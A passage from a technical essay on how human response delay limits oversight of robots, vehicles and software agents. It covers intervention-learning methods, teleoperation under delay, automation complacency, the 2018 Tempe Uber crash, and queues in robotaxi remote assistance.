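Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human experts in three simulated driving tasks. An attempt ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. In the last two tasks, a car could also run out of time before finishing.

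| Task | Terminated, HG-DAgger | Terminated, new method | Completed, HG-DAgger | Completed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% | not measured | not measured |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% | 61% | 72% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% | 52% | 51% |

On the highway, the car also travelled nearly twice as far on average as with HG-DAgger, though slightly more slowly. The benefit was much smaller at the intersection, where the other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road. This limited how many attempts any policy could complete. The highway experiment also had about 2,200 takeovers to learn from, at least twice as many as either of the other tasks.

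Part of the highway improvement came from training the new method on extra data from unsupervised drives, in which every crash automatically received a label of 4. HG-DAgger can't use such drives because they contain no corrections to copy. Without them, the new method's termination rate was 50%, still well below 85%.

The person's hindsight also mattered. When the researchers replaced the labels with the threshold they had asked the expert to aim for, the termination rate rose from 34% to 58%. People evidently did not take over exactly when asked. Some reacted too late to prevent a crash, and others saw a mistake developing but seemed to wait in case the car recovered.

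### Waiting to see whether the robot recovers

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to step in. Eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. Across 24 training runs, the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

To analyse these steps, they trained a separate policy for each task and used it to estimate how good the robot's chosen action was compared with the best available. They also used it to estimate how close the robot was to success, and measured progress by comparing this estimate with the one from several steps earlier.

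People typically took over after the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had begun to move further away, and this was true of every participant and every task. The robot's latest action, however, was about as good when people took over as at other times.

The researchers then built a simple model that predicts a takeover when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. They compared it on data they had set aside with a model based on the quality of the latest action:

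| Model | Takeovers it predicted | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over nine steps | 61% | 18% |
| Quality of the latest action | 45% | 11% |
| Random guessing at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |

Lack of progress is therefore the better predictor, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. People's decisions must also depend on things that aren't in the model, such as their patience or what they expect the robot to do next.

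Participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers described the task in those terms, the instructions may have encouraged participants to wait until the robot stalled. Waiting also risked no damage, because the robot arm was simulated. People would probably intervene sooner beside a real machine that could injure someone.

The results suggest that operators delay partly on purpose. Someone who sees an arm miss a peg by a centimetre doesn't yet know whether it will correct itself, and taking over immediately would often be unnecessary. Sirius's two seconds may likewise include time spent watching for a recovery, as well as the time needed to notice the problem and move a hand. Faster reflexes or a better control device would shorten only the time needed to notice and move.

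The delay will probably also change as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues expect people to trust a better policy to recover from small errors, and raised the threshold during their experiments to imitate this. A window that fits the first day's takeovers could be too short a month later. It also becomes harder to interpret why people don't intervene, because they may be giving the agent a chance to recover.

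### When a takeover is not about the latest action

Some methods treat an intervention as a judgement of what the agent was doing at that moment. One of them, RLIF, uses ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for each step at which someone intervenes and 0 for every other step. If people intervene after a stall, no single action deserves that penalty. For example, a robot arm may hover uselessly beside a peg for eight steps and begin a sensible new attempt on the ninth, just as the person loses patience and intervenes. RLIF then penalises the new attempt directly.

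Reinforcement learning can attribute some of a penalty to earlier steps, because it lowers the value of any state that tends to lead to a penalty. But this works only if the program has enough examples to distinguish the real cause from the actions that happened to come later.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) measured how delay affects RLIF. A simulated supervisor stopped the agent a fixed number of steps after it did something unacceptable. With no delay, the trained policies succeeded in 62% of attempts. This fell to 46% with a delay of 4 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. The decline was uneven, with 27% success at 8 steps and 44% at 12, and results varied widely between training runs. If an attempt ended during the delay, the stop was applied to its last step, which could come long after the agent's unacceptable action.

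The paper's own method, RIFT, succeeded in at least 99% of attempts at every delay up to 64 steps. It starts with a policy learned from demonstrations and penalises the agent for interventions and for departing from that policy. When the penalty for an intervention falls on the wrong action, the earlier policy still guides the agent.

This protection depends on starting with a useful policy. In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, RIFT hardly improved a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded in nearly half its attempts. The experiments also used a fixed delay instead of human supervisors, and a fixed delay is easier to learn from than one that depends on a person's patience.

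Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for the actions a person takes during an intervention, which encourages it to try similar ones. It does not judge the actions that led up to the intervention. But reinforcement learning would normally pass the bonus back to the states before the intervention. If each step back reduces the bonus by 1%, a state ten steps earlier still receives about 90% of it. The robot would then learn to value getting stuck, because the intervention that follows brings a bonus.

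To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of future reward. The first uses only the task's reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for the value of all later steps. The bonus therefore applies to the person's actions and never spreads back to the steps before the intervention. When the researchers used a single estimate instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

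The bonus is small because people's corrections were often poor. After the average correction, reaching the goal would take about three times as many steps as after the best action, and 30% of interventions left the robot further from success than before. Poor corrections are also a problem for HG-DAgger, which copies them as if they were expert behaviour.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six training methods, including versions of Q-OIL, on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, HG-DAgger learned something but fell behind, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. The researchers then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. With supervisors that reacted to the quality of the latest action, HG-DAgger did better than it had with people. Those that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of all six methods as people had. Tests that simulate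 prompt, action-by-action interventions may therefore favour methods that work less well with real supervisors.

All these methods learn from late takeovers without making them earlier. FIRE, a system by Ablett and colleagues, is designed to reduce the need for quick reactions by predicting failures itself. It learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from an expert's, and halts the robot when several steps in a row look unlike the expert's. The person then judges whether the robot would have failed. If so, they take over from a standstill, with as much time as they need. If not, FIRE requires a longer run of suspicious steps before it halts the robot again. If FIRE misses a failure and the person has to stop the robot, it requires a shorter run in future.

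When the method misses a failure, catching it still depends on the person's reaction time. Ablett and colleagues also limit the method to slow tasks, such as handling objects on a table, because the robot has to be able to stop partway through a movement.

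## Steering a remote machine through a delay

FIRE halts the robot before a person takes over, but in teleoperation, where a person directly controls a machine from a distance, the operator steers the whole time. The operator often has to make the next correction before seeing the effect of the last one. With a delay, the operator may keep correcting an error that no longer exists.

### Why delay causes overshoot

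Suppose a remote arm is 10 centimetres to the right of its target, and the operator moves it back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen. An error of 10 centimetres produces a speed of 10 centimetres per second. It takes 2 seconds for the picture to reach the operator and for the operator's response to take effect.

For the first 2 seconds the arm therefore keeps moving left at full speed. It passes the target after 1 second, but the operator's response to this takes effect only at 3 seconds. By then the arm is 15 centimetres to the left of the target, further away than when it started. The operator then steers it back and overshoots by even more on the other side.

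Let x(t) be the error at time t, let τ (tau) be the total delay, and let K be the gain, which is the speed of the correction divided by the error the operator sees. Then

dx/dt = −K x(t − τ).

The loop is stable, meaning that the swings die out, only if

Kτ < π/2, or about 1.57.

At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. In a steady swing, the arm moves fastest a quarter of a cycle after the error peaks. The operator's strongest correction takes effect τ seconds after that peak, so a full cycle lasts 4τ. The arm's top speed is then 2π/(4τ) times the largest error. The operator commands a top speed of K times that error, so K must equal π/(2τ).

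A longer delay forces the operator to correct errors more slowly. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds, K has to stay below about 3.1 per second, so the operator can correct a 10-centimetre error at up to about 31 centimetres per second. With a delay of 2 seconds, the limit on K falls to about 0.8 per second, and the maximum speed to about 8 centimetres per second. To avoid any overshoot, Kτ can be no more than about 0.37, which lowers the maximum speed to about 7 centimetres per second for the 0.5-second delay and about 2 for the 2-second delay.

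Delay affects real operators much as this equation describes, though not exactly, because they can anticipate what the machine will do. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) reports that surgical robots can overshoot and swing with delays of only 50 milliseconds. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), operators steered a simulated robot hand to randomly placed targets. For a target 2 centimetres wide, they took about 13 seconds on average without added delay, 26 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with an extra 800. They overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and reversed. Once the system's delay was below about 100 milliseconds, shortening it further helped little.

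Operators often reduce K by slowing down. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that the speed and accuracy of people driving a mobile robot first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Engineers can also reduce K by making the machine move less for a given hand movement. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) reports that this improved performance in robotic surgery with a communication delay.

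A robot trained on recordings of an operator can also learn the operator's overshoots and corrections for delay, even though the robot has no such delay itself. The Maniformer team found that robots trained on recordings with unnecessary detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, engineers wanted to operate machines on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reports that people had assumed such delays would make it impossible to handle objects remotely.

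Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell tested remote manipulation through a delay at MIT in 1963. Operators controlled an arm that moved in two directions and had two parallel fingers for grasping a small block. They could see the fingers clearly, but the arm responded to their commands after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Ferrell continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), and a 1965 paper with the same title.

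The operators could do the task even when it required considerable accuracy. They used a strategy now called move-and-wait. They moved the arm without seeing the result, held still until the picture caught up, and then made a smaller move to correct the remaining error. This avoids the instability because the arm has been still for a full delay before each correction, so the screen shows the current error.

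Operators moved and waited so consistently that Sheridan and Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. Farajiparvar and colleagues give the formula with separate terms for reacting, moving, pausing and grasping. Combining some of these terms gives

T = T₀ + N(t_r + t_d) + t_d.

T is the completion time, T₀ is roughly the time the task takes without a delay, and N is the number of moves followed by a wait. t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds, and t_d is the delay. The last t_d covers the final grasp. Each wait therefore adds the same amount of time, t_r + t_d.

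For a task that takes 5 seconds without a delay, the formula gives these times:

| Delay | Time with 3 waits | Time with 8 waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 9.6 s | 15.6 s |
| 2.1 s | 14.0 s | 25.5 s |
| 3.2 s | 18.4 s | 35.4 s |

With a delay of 3.2 seconds and three waits, halving the operator's reaction time would save only 0.3 seconds, while aiming well enough to need one fewer move would save 3.4 seconds.

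Ferrell found that the number of waits increased in proportion to the logarithm of the distance divided by the permitted error. This would follow if each move left, say, a quarter of the distance still to go. From 16 centimetres away, the first move would leave 4 centimetres, the second 1 and the third 0.25, so getting four times closer would take only one more move.

### A more capable arm

The MIT arm was very basic, so Black (1970) repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. Black delayed the picture by recording it on one video machine and running the tape 26.25 inches to a second machine that played it back. The tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, so the delay was 3.5 seconds.

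Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. They did 360 trials, half with the delay. None had heard of the earlier studies, and Black didn't suggest a strategy, but all three adopted move-and-wait. Their first moves were too large, though they overshot less with practice.

Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it, though the ratio would differ with another delay. Black confirmed that completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and that each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. Most of the waits came during the final positioning, where precision mattered most. When the students put the plate over the peg, the size of the hole clearly affected positioning time with a delay but made little difference without one.

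The television picture gave little sense of depth, so without a delay the students moved the object quickly back and forth until it looked aligned. With a 3.5-second delay they couldn't do this, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it.

Operators also had difficulty holding still during a wait. The remote arm copied every movement of the operator's arm, so even breathing could move it out of position. Black recommended a brake to lock the controls.

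Operators also use move-and-wait with much shorter delays. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants began using it when the delay was 200 or 300 milliseconds.

### When the operator cannot wait

Move-and-wait works only if nothing important changes during the wait. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), operators had to follow a target that never stopped. Its motion combined four regular swings, the fastest repeating every 3.75 seconds. With a total delay of about 1.9 seconds, an operator who copied the fastest swing would be half a cycle behind and always move in the wrong direction.

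Driving a remote vehicle poses a similar problem unless the vehicle stops during each delay. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested people driving at 2 to 5 miles per hour with a delay of 2.6 seconds. At 5 miles per hour, the vehicle travels almost 6 metres during that delay.

*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) tested how well people steer through a delay when they have no time to wait. Participants steered a robot arm past eight gates with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Above 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause. In the last round, sounds and on-screen signals cued them to pass each gate in time to finish within 90 seconds. They made larger errors than when they set their own pace, the errors grew with the delay, and some people couldn't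 finish. But the study had only 12 participants, and the differences between delays were not statistically significant across the whole group.

### Sending goals instead of movements

Even when the operator can wait out the delay after each movement, a long task with many precise movements may take too long. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while the machine runs the fast control loop itself. For example, the operator tells the machine to pick up a block instead of steering its fingers towards it. The machine uses its own sensors to correct its movements and stops when it has finished.

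The machine's sensors and motors are in the same place, so its own control loop has hardly any transmission delay. The operator still sees everything late, but needs to wait only once per goal. With a 3.5-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time, 12 waits take about 44 seconds, while one wait at the end of an automatic sequence takes 3.7 seconds.

Supervisory control can also help when there is no transmission delay, because a machine may need to react to a slipping object or an approaching obstacle faster than even a person standing beside it could.

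McCandlish tried an early version on a computer. Operators used knobs to move a pair of fingers across a screen, pick up a block and put it into a hole. They could also switch on three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower and release the block. Operators could not steer while a routine was running, but they could switch it off before it finished.

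The routines reduced the effort of watching closely more than they saved time, and operators needed more training to use them than to steer directly. McCandlish noticed that operators still wanted to see what was happening during a routine, to reassure themselves that it was working as they intended.

A later test at NASA found a clearer benefit. In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues compared three ways for the humanoid robot Robonaut to grasp a handrail:

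| Method | Time | Greatest force on the handrail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, no delay | 25 s | 117 newtons |
| Operator, 2-second delay | 48 s | 137 newtons |
| Automatic grasp | 35 s | 28 newtons |

The automatic grasp was slower than an operator without a delay but faster than one with a delay, and it used much less force than either. The operators had only a picture to guide them, so better force feedback might have narrowed the difference in force.

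Supervisory control becomes essential when delays last for minutes. In the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues give the example of NASA's Mars rovers, which receive a goal from Earth and use their own sensors to reach it. This requires a machine competent enough to reach the goal. In 2019, *Motion Scaling Solutions* described supervisory control as practical only in structured environments, so it turned to other remedies for surgery.

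### Predictive displays

Another remedy is to show operators where the machine probably is now. Hambuchen and colleagues describe displays that draw a model of the robot over the delayed video, showing where the robot should be after carrying out the commands already on their way to it. The operator can steer the model without waiting for the video.

A perfect prediction would remove the transmission delay from τ, leaving only the person's reaction time and the machine's response. With 2.6 seconds of transmission and 0.4 seconds for the other two combined, τ would fall from 3 seconds to 0.4, and the highest stable gain would rise from about 0.5 to 3.9 per second.

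In practice the benefit can be much smaller. *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* tested a predictive system based on a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of a robot and its surroundings. Operators used it while suturing:

| Delay | Time without prediction | Time with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 343 s | 340 s |
| 300 ms | 405 s | 388 s |
| 600 ms | 517 s | 483 s |
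| 900 ms | 707 s | 638 s |

With a 900-millisecond delay, suturing without prediction took 364 seconds longer than with almost no delay. Prediction cut that added time by 69 seconds, or about a fifth. It cut the added time by about a fifth at 600 milliseconds and a little over a quarter at 300.

A predictive display can be wrong when the remote scene behaves differently from the display's model. The software can usually calculate the path of an arm moving through empty space from the operator's commands. Soft tissue that stretches, an object that slips or a person who walks into the scene is much harder to predict. If an object starts to slide at 1 centimetre per second and the delay is 6 seconds, the display will show it 6 centimetres from its true position, and the operator may confidently steer to the wrong place.

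Robonaut's operators worked in a virtual scene and could get several tasks ahead of the robot. Hambuchen and colleagues note that if an object isn't where the software predicted, the operator usually has to do a lot of work to return to a valid plan.

### Overseeing an agent that keeps acting

Move-and-wait relies on the remote arm stopping when the operator stops, but an autonomous agent chooses its own next action. If it acts every 0.1 seconds and a person's response takes 3.5 seconds to reach it, the agent begins 35 more actions in the meantime. Move-and-wait would therefore require the system to make the agent wait too.

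Even when the operator waits after each move, the move has to be safe to make without feedback. An operator can usually move a misplaced robot finger back, but waiting after the command that deleted PocketOS's database would not have helped.

Predictive displays don't transfer easily to autonomous agents either. With a remote arm, the operator has already chosen the commands, so the software only has to calculate their effects. With an autonomous agent, the software would also have to predict the agent's decisions to show what it will have done by the time the overseer's response arrives.

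Supervisory control is a much closer comparison, because people already use software agents this way. They state a goal, and the agent chooses and carries out the individual commands. The person no longer has to steer each action, but is left watching automation that works correctly most of the time. McCandlish's routines each did one short job and then gave control back, whereas a software agent with a broad goal may run for hours before it does.

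A person can also overcorrect when setting goals. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a warehouse. Every hour, its manager checks a stock report that is 24 hours old and tells the agent to order a quarter of the shortage shown. If deliveries are immediate, the agent will have ordered six times the original shortage before the first delivery appears in the report. With K at 0.25 per hour and τ at 24 hours, Kτ is 6, far above the stable limit. The manager could order less each time, or keep track of orders that aren't yet in the report.

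Engineers can often greatly reduce the transmission delay. Niemeyer and colleagues describe two German robots in orbit that people controlled from the ground. The first, ROTEX, flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 with a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. The second, ROKVISS, launched in 2004 and worked outside the International Space Station. It used a direct radio link and had a delay of about 20 milliseconds.

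If the operator takes 0.25 seconds to respond, cutting the transmission delay from 6.5 seconds to 0.02 reduces the total from 6.75 seconds to 0.27. Removing the remaining 0.02 seconds would only reduce the total to 0.25. Distance also limits how short the delay can be, since a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back.

When a person oversees a software agent, the person usually adds far more delay than the network does. Making the network a tenth of a second faster would make almost no difference to someone who has to read a 200-word plan before responding.

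## Taking over from automation that usually works

People in a reaction-time test know that a signal will come within seconds. Someone supervising a reliable machine may wait hours for a failure, and when it happens they may be looking elsewhere or may not know what the machine was doing. L then includes the time it takes to look back at the machine and catch up.

### Long watches

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in their watches. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. During a two-hour watch, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

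If misses were independent, someone who missed 15% of signals would catch ten in a row about 20% of the time, and someone who missed 27% would do so about 4% of the time. Mackworth's participants also had about a dozen double steps to find every half-hour, while someone watching a dependable machine may see no failure for weeks.

### Complacency

Attention can also decline because people come to trust the machine. Researchers use the term automation complacency for monitoring an automated system less carefully than one should. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the evidence on complacency. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites examples from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People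 are less complacent when the task is simple, and they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a machine does, the more its operator loses the skill to do the job and awareness of what is going on. Operators are then least prepared when the machine needs them to step in.

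Psychologists call this second loss a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is relevant around you. A driver who has been steering already knows where the nearby cars are and how fast they are moving, but a passenger who looks up from a book has to find this out before choosing whether to brake or steer.

### How long drivers take to intervene

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control after automation fails or signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, a car drove itself until a warning or an event on the road required the driver to take over. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, and these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation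 of 1.45 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 260 feet in 2.72 seconds.

The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the situations differed so much. In one of the fastest conditions, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, people had a 60-second countdown and presumably saw no need to hurry.

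Urgency had a strong effect across the studies. The mean was 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one, and 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 s |
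| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning instead of no warning | −0.58 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

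Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a takeover time doesn't necessarily show how quickly they could have acted. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. But drivers can't hurry if they don't know the situation is urgent, and those looking at a phone often don't know.

The practice effect also suggests that the studies may underestimate takeover times on real roads. A participant who has already had one takeover expects another. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Most people in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong before the session ends.

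The 2.72 seconds is also an average of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation on these results, that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Times also varied more between people in conditions with a longer average.

### First touch and competent control

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. By then the driver has usually looked at the road and put a hand on the wheel, but may not yet understand the situation. A driver who hears an alarm can brake hard within a second and only then notice a lorry close behind.

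Zhang and colleagues measured only the time to this first action, not how well people drove afterwards. But they summarise two earlier reviews of how much time a driver needs. One judged that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and the other judged that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Both figures are at least two and a half times the average takeover time.

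For oversight, where L should end depends on the response needed. If stopping is always safe, L may only need to run until the person first presses a brake or stop button. If the person has to steer round an obstacle or finish a task the machine abandoned, L should run until they have made a sound correction.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself was travelling at about 44 miles per hour through Tempe. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

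| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards a phone. |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and the system classifies them as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 s | The system reclassifies the pedestrian as an unknown, stationary object. |
| 4.2 s | It changes the classification back to a vehicle. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
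| 2.6 s | The system classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 s | It switches to an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it. |
| 1.2 s | It switches back to a bicycle, now fully in the car's path. Steering round it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins. |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown. |
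| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left. |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour. |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes. |

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted their path. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the pedestrian as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would usually continue along that lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

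Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system didn't warn the operator when the second began. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

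H was 5.6 seconds, counting from the first detection. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop with full braking, so L + S ≤ H leaves 3.5 seconds for the person's response. The NTSB gives the same limit, which is cautious because a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one that keeps its speed. The car needed only about 70 feet to stop, so an operator who braked up to about a second later could still have avoided the crash.

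The operator began to steer 5.58 seconds after the first detection, too late to change the car's path, and braked 6.3 seconds after the detection. For braking, L was therefore longer than H even before counting the car's stopping time.

Most of L passed while the operator was looking down, so slow reflexes were not the main cause. Once the operator looked up, they took about a second to start steering, which is within the range Green gives for ordinary drivers. According to records, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and the operator looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

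An attentive operator might not have seen the pedestrian at once, because the car was still coming out of a bend until 3.9 seconds before impact. An operator who braked 1.5 seconds after that, Green's figure for reacting to something that suddenly crosses the road, would have had 2.4 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

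That may be slightly optimistic for a supervisor. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian in the road can brake immediately, but an operator following Uber's instructions might first have waited to see whether the car would slow down. People supervising robot arms similarly wait to see whether the arms recover.

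The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for any human to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system warned that it was disengaging. Even a warning at the start of the suppression would have come only 1.2 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency may be the wrong word for watching television at work, which Uber's rules forbade. But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, although it rarely checked the camera recordings. The conditions also encouraged complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Several months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew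 from two people to one.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not respond, it avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the suppression and returned to two-person crews.

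### One person with several machines

If a machine rarely needs help, one person can look after several. Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number that a person can manage the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

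Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a person's attention. While the first robot works alone, the person has time to help four others, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

The interaction time has to include working out what each robot has been doing. If this adds 5 seconds to every visit, the fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

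The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the one before. In practice, two may need help at once, and at other times none will. Suppose the two times still average 60 and 15 seconds but follow exponential distributions. A person with five robots would then be idle about 20% of the time, yet a robot would still wait about 19 seconds on average for help to begin. With the 15 seconds of help, it would take about 34 seconds on average to get the robot working again.

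A robot that stops when it needs help only loses time while it waits. Fan-out is a poor guide to safety if the machines keep moving. The Tempe car had driven itself for about 19 minutes since the operator last took control, which suggests a long neglect time, but then it needed a response within a few seconds. An operator who was attending to another car for 15 seconds at that point would have missed the whole event.

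### How queues add to response latency

Supervisors often work through a queue of requests. Even if they can eventually answer every request, the wait in the queue can make L much longer than the time they spend on each one.

Suppose one person answers requests in the order they arrive and needs 30 seconds for each on average, so they can answer μ = 2 per minute. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute. If the review times follow an exponential distribution, the mean time from a request to its answer is

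1 / (μ − λ).

With 1.8 requests a minute, this gives 1/(2 − 1.8) = 5 minutes, and the person works on the request for only half a minute of that time.

| Requests per minute | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 min |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 min |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 min |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 min |

The queue forms because random requests sometimes arrive in bunches. The reviewer can't use a quiet minute to get ahead on requests that haven't arrived yet, and a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to catch up after a bunch. Variation in the length of reviews lengthens the queue, but one would form without it. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time from request to answer at 1.8 requests a minute would still be 2.75 minutes.

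With a mean wait of 5 minutes, about 5% of requests take more than 15 minutes to get an answer, and only about 18% get one within a minute. If the machine keeps acting while it waits, few answers would arrive before an H of one minute.

Slightly faster reviews can greatly shorten the wait. If the average review took 15 seconds instead of 30, the mean time to an answer would fall from 5 minutes to about 27 seconds. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue, with reviews still averaging 30 seconds, would reduce it to about 38 seconds. Extra staff can greatly reduce L when there is a queue.

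### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use such queues. When a car meets something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for advice to a person in an operations centre. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies developing driverless cars and trucks how this works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can suggest what a truck should do but cannot drive it, and that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

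The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares communication delays between vehicles and remote staff. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives the same figures for Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company.

| Company | Published one-way transmission delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms for US centres and 250 ms for centres abroad |
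| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | None |

The senator's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, where the delay is longer. But the delay figures cover only transmission. Waymo wrote to the senator that the average time from a request to an answer, including the person's review, is "a matter of seconds". If that means 5 seconds, moving the work from the Philippines to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds on the round trip, or 4% of the total.

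The scene can change a lot while the person looks at it. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 1.25 metres during a 250-millisecond transmission and 25 metres in 5 seconds. The companies say their cars therefore check any advice against current conditions and can reject it.

Waymo also says its staff are not there to prevent collisions. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, handles any emergency itself and resolves most of its requests before a person answers. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they request help. Unlike Uber's design in Tempe, these systems don't rely on a person to respond within H.

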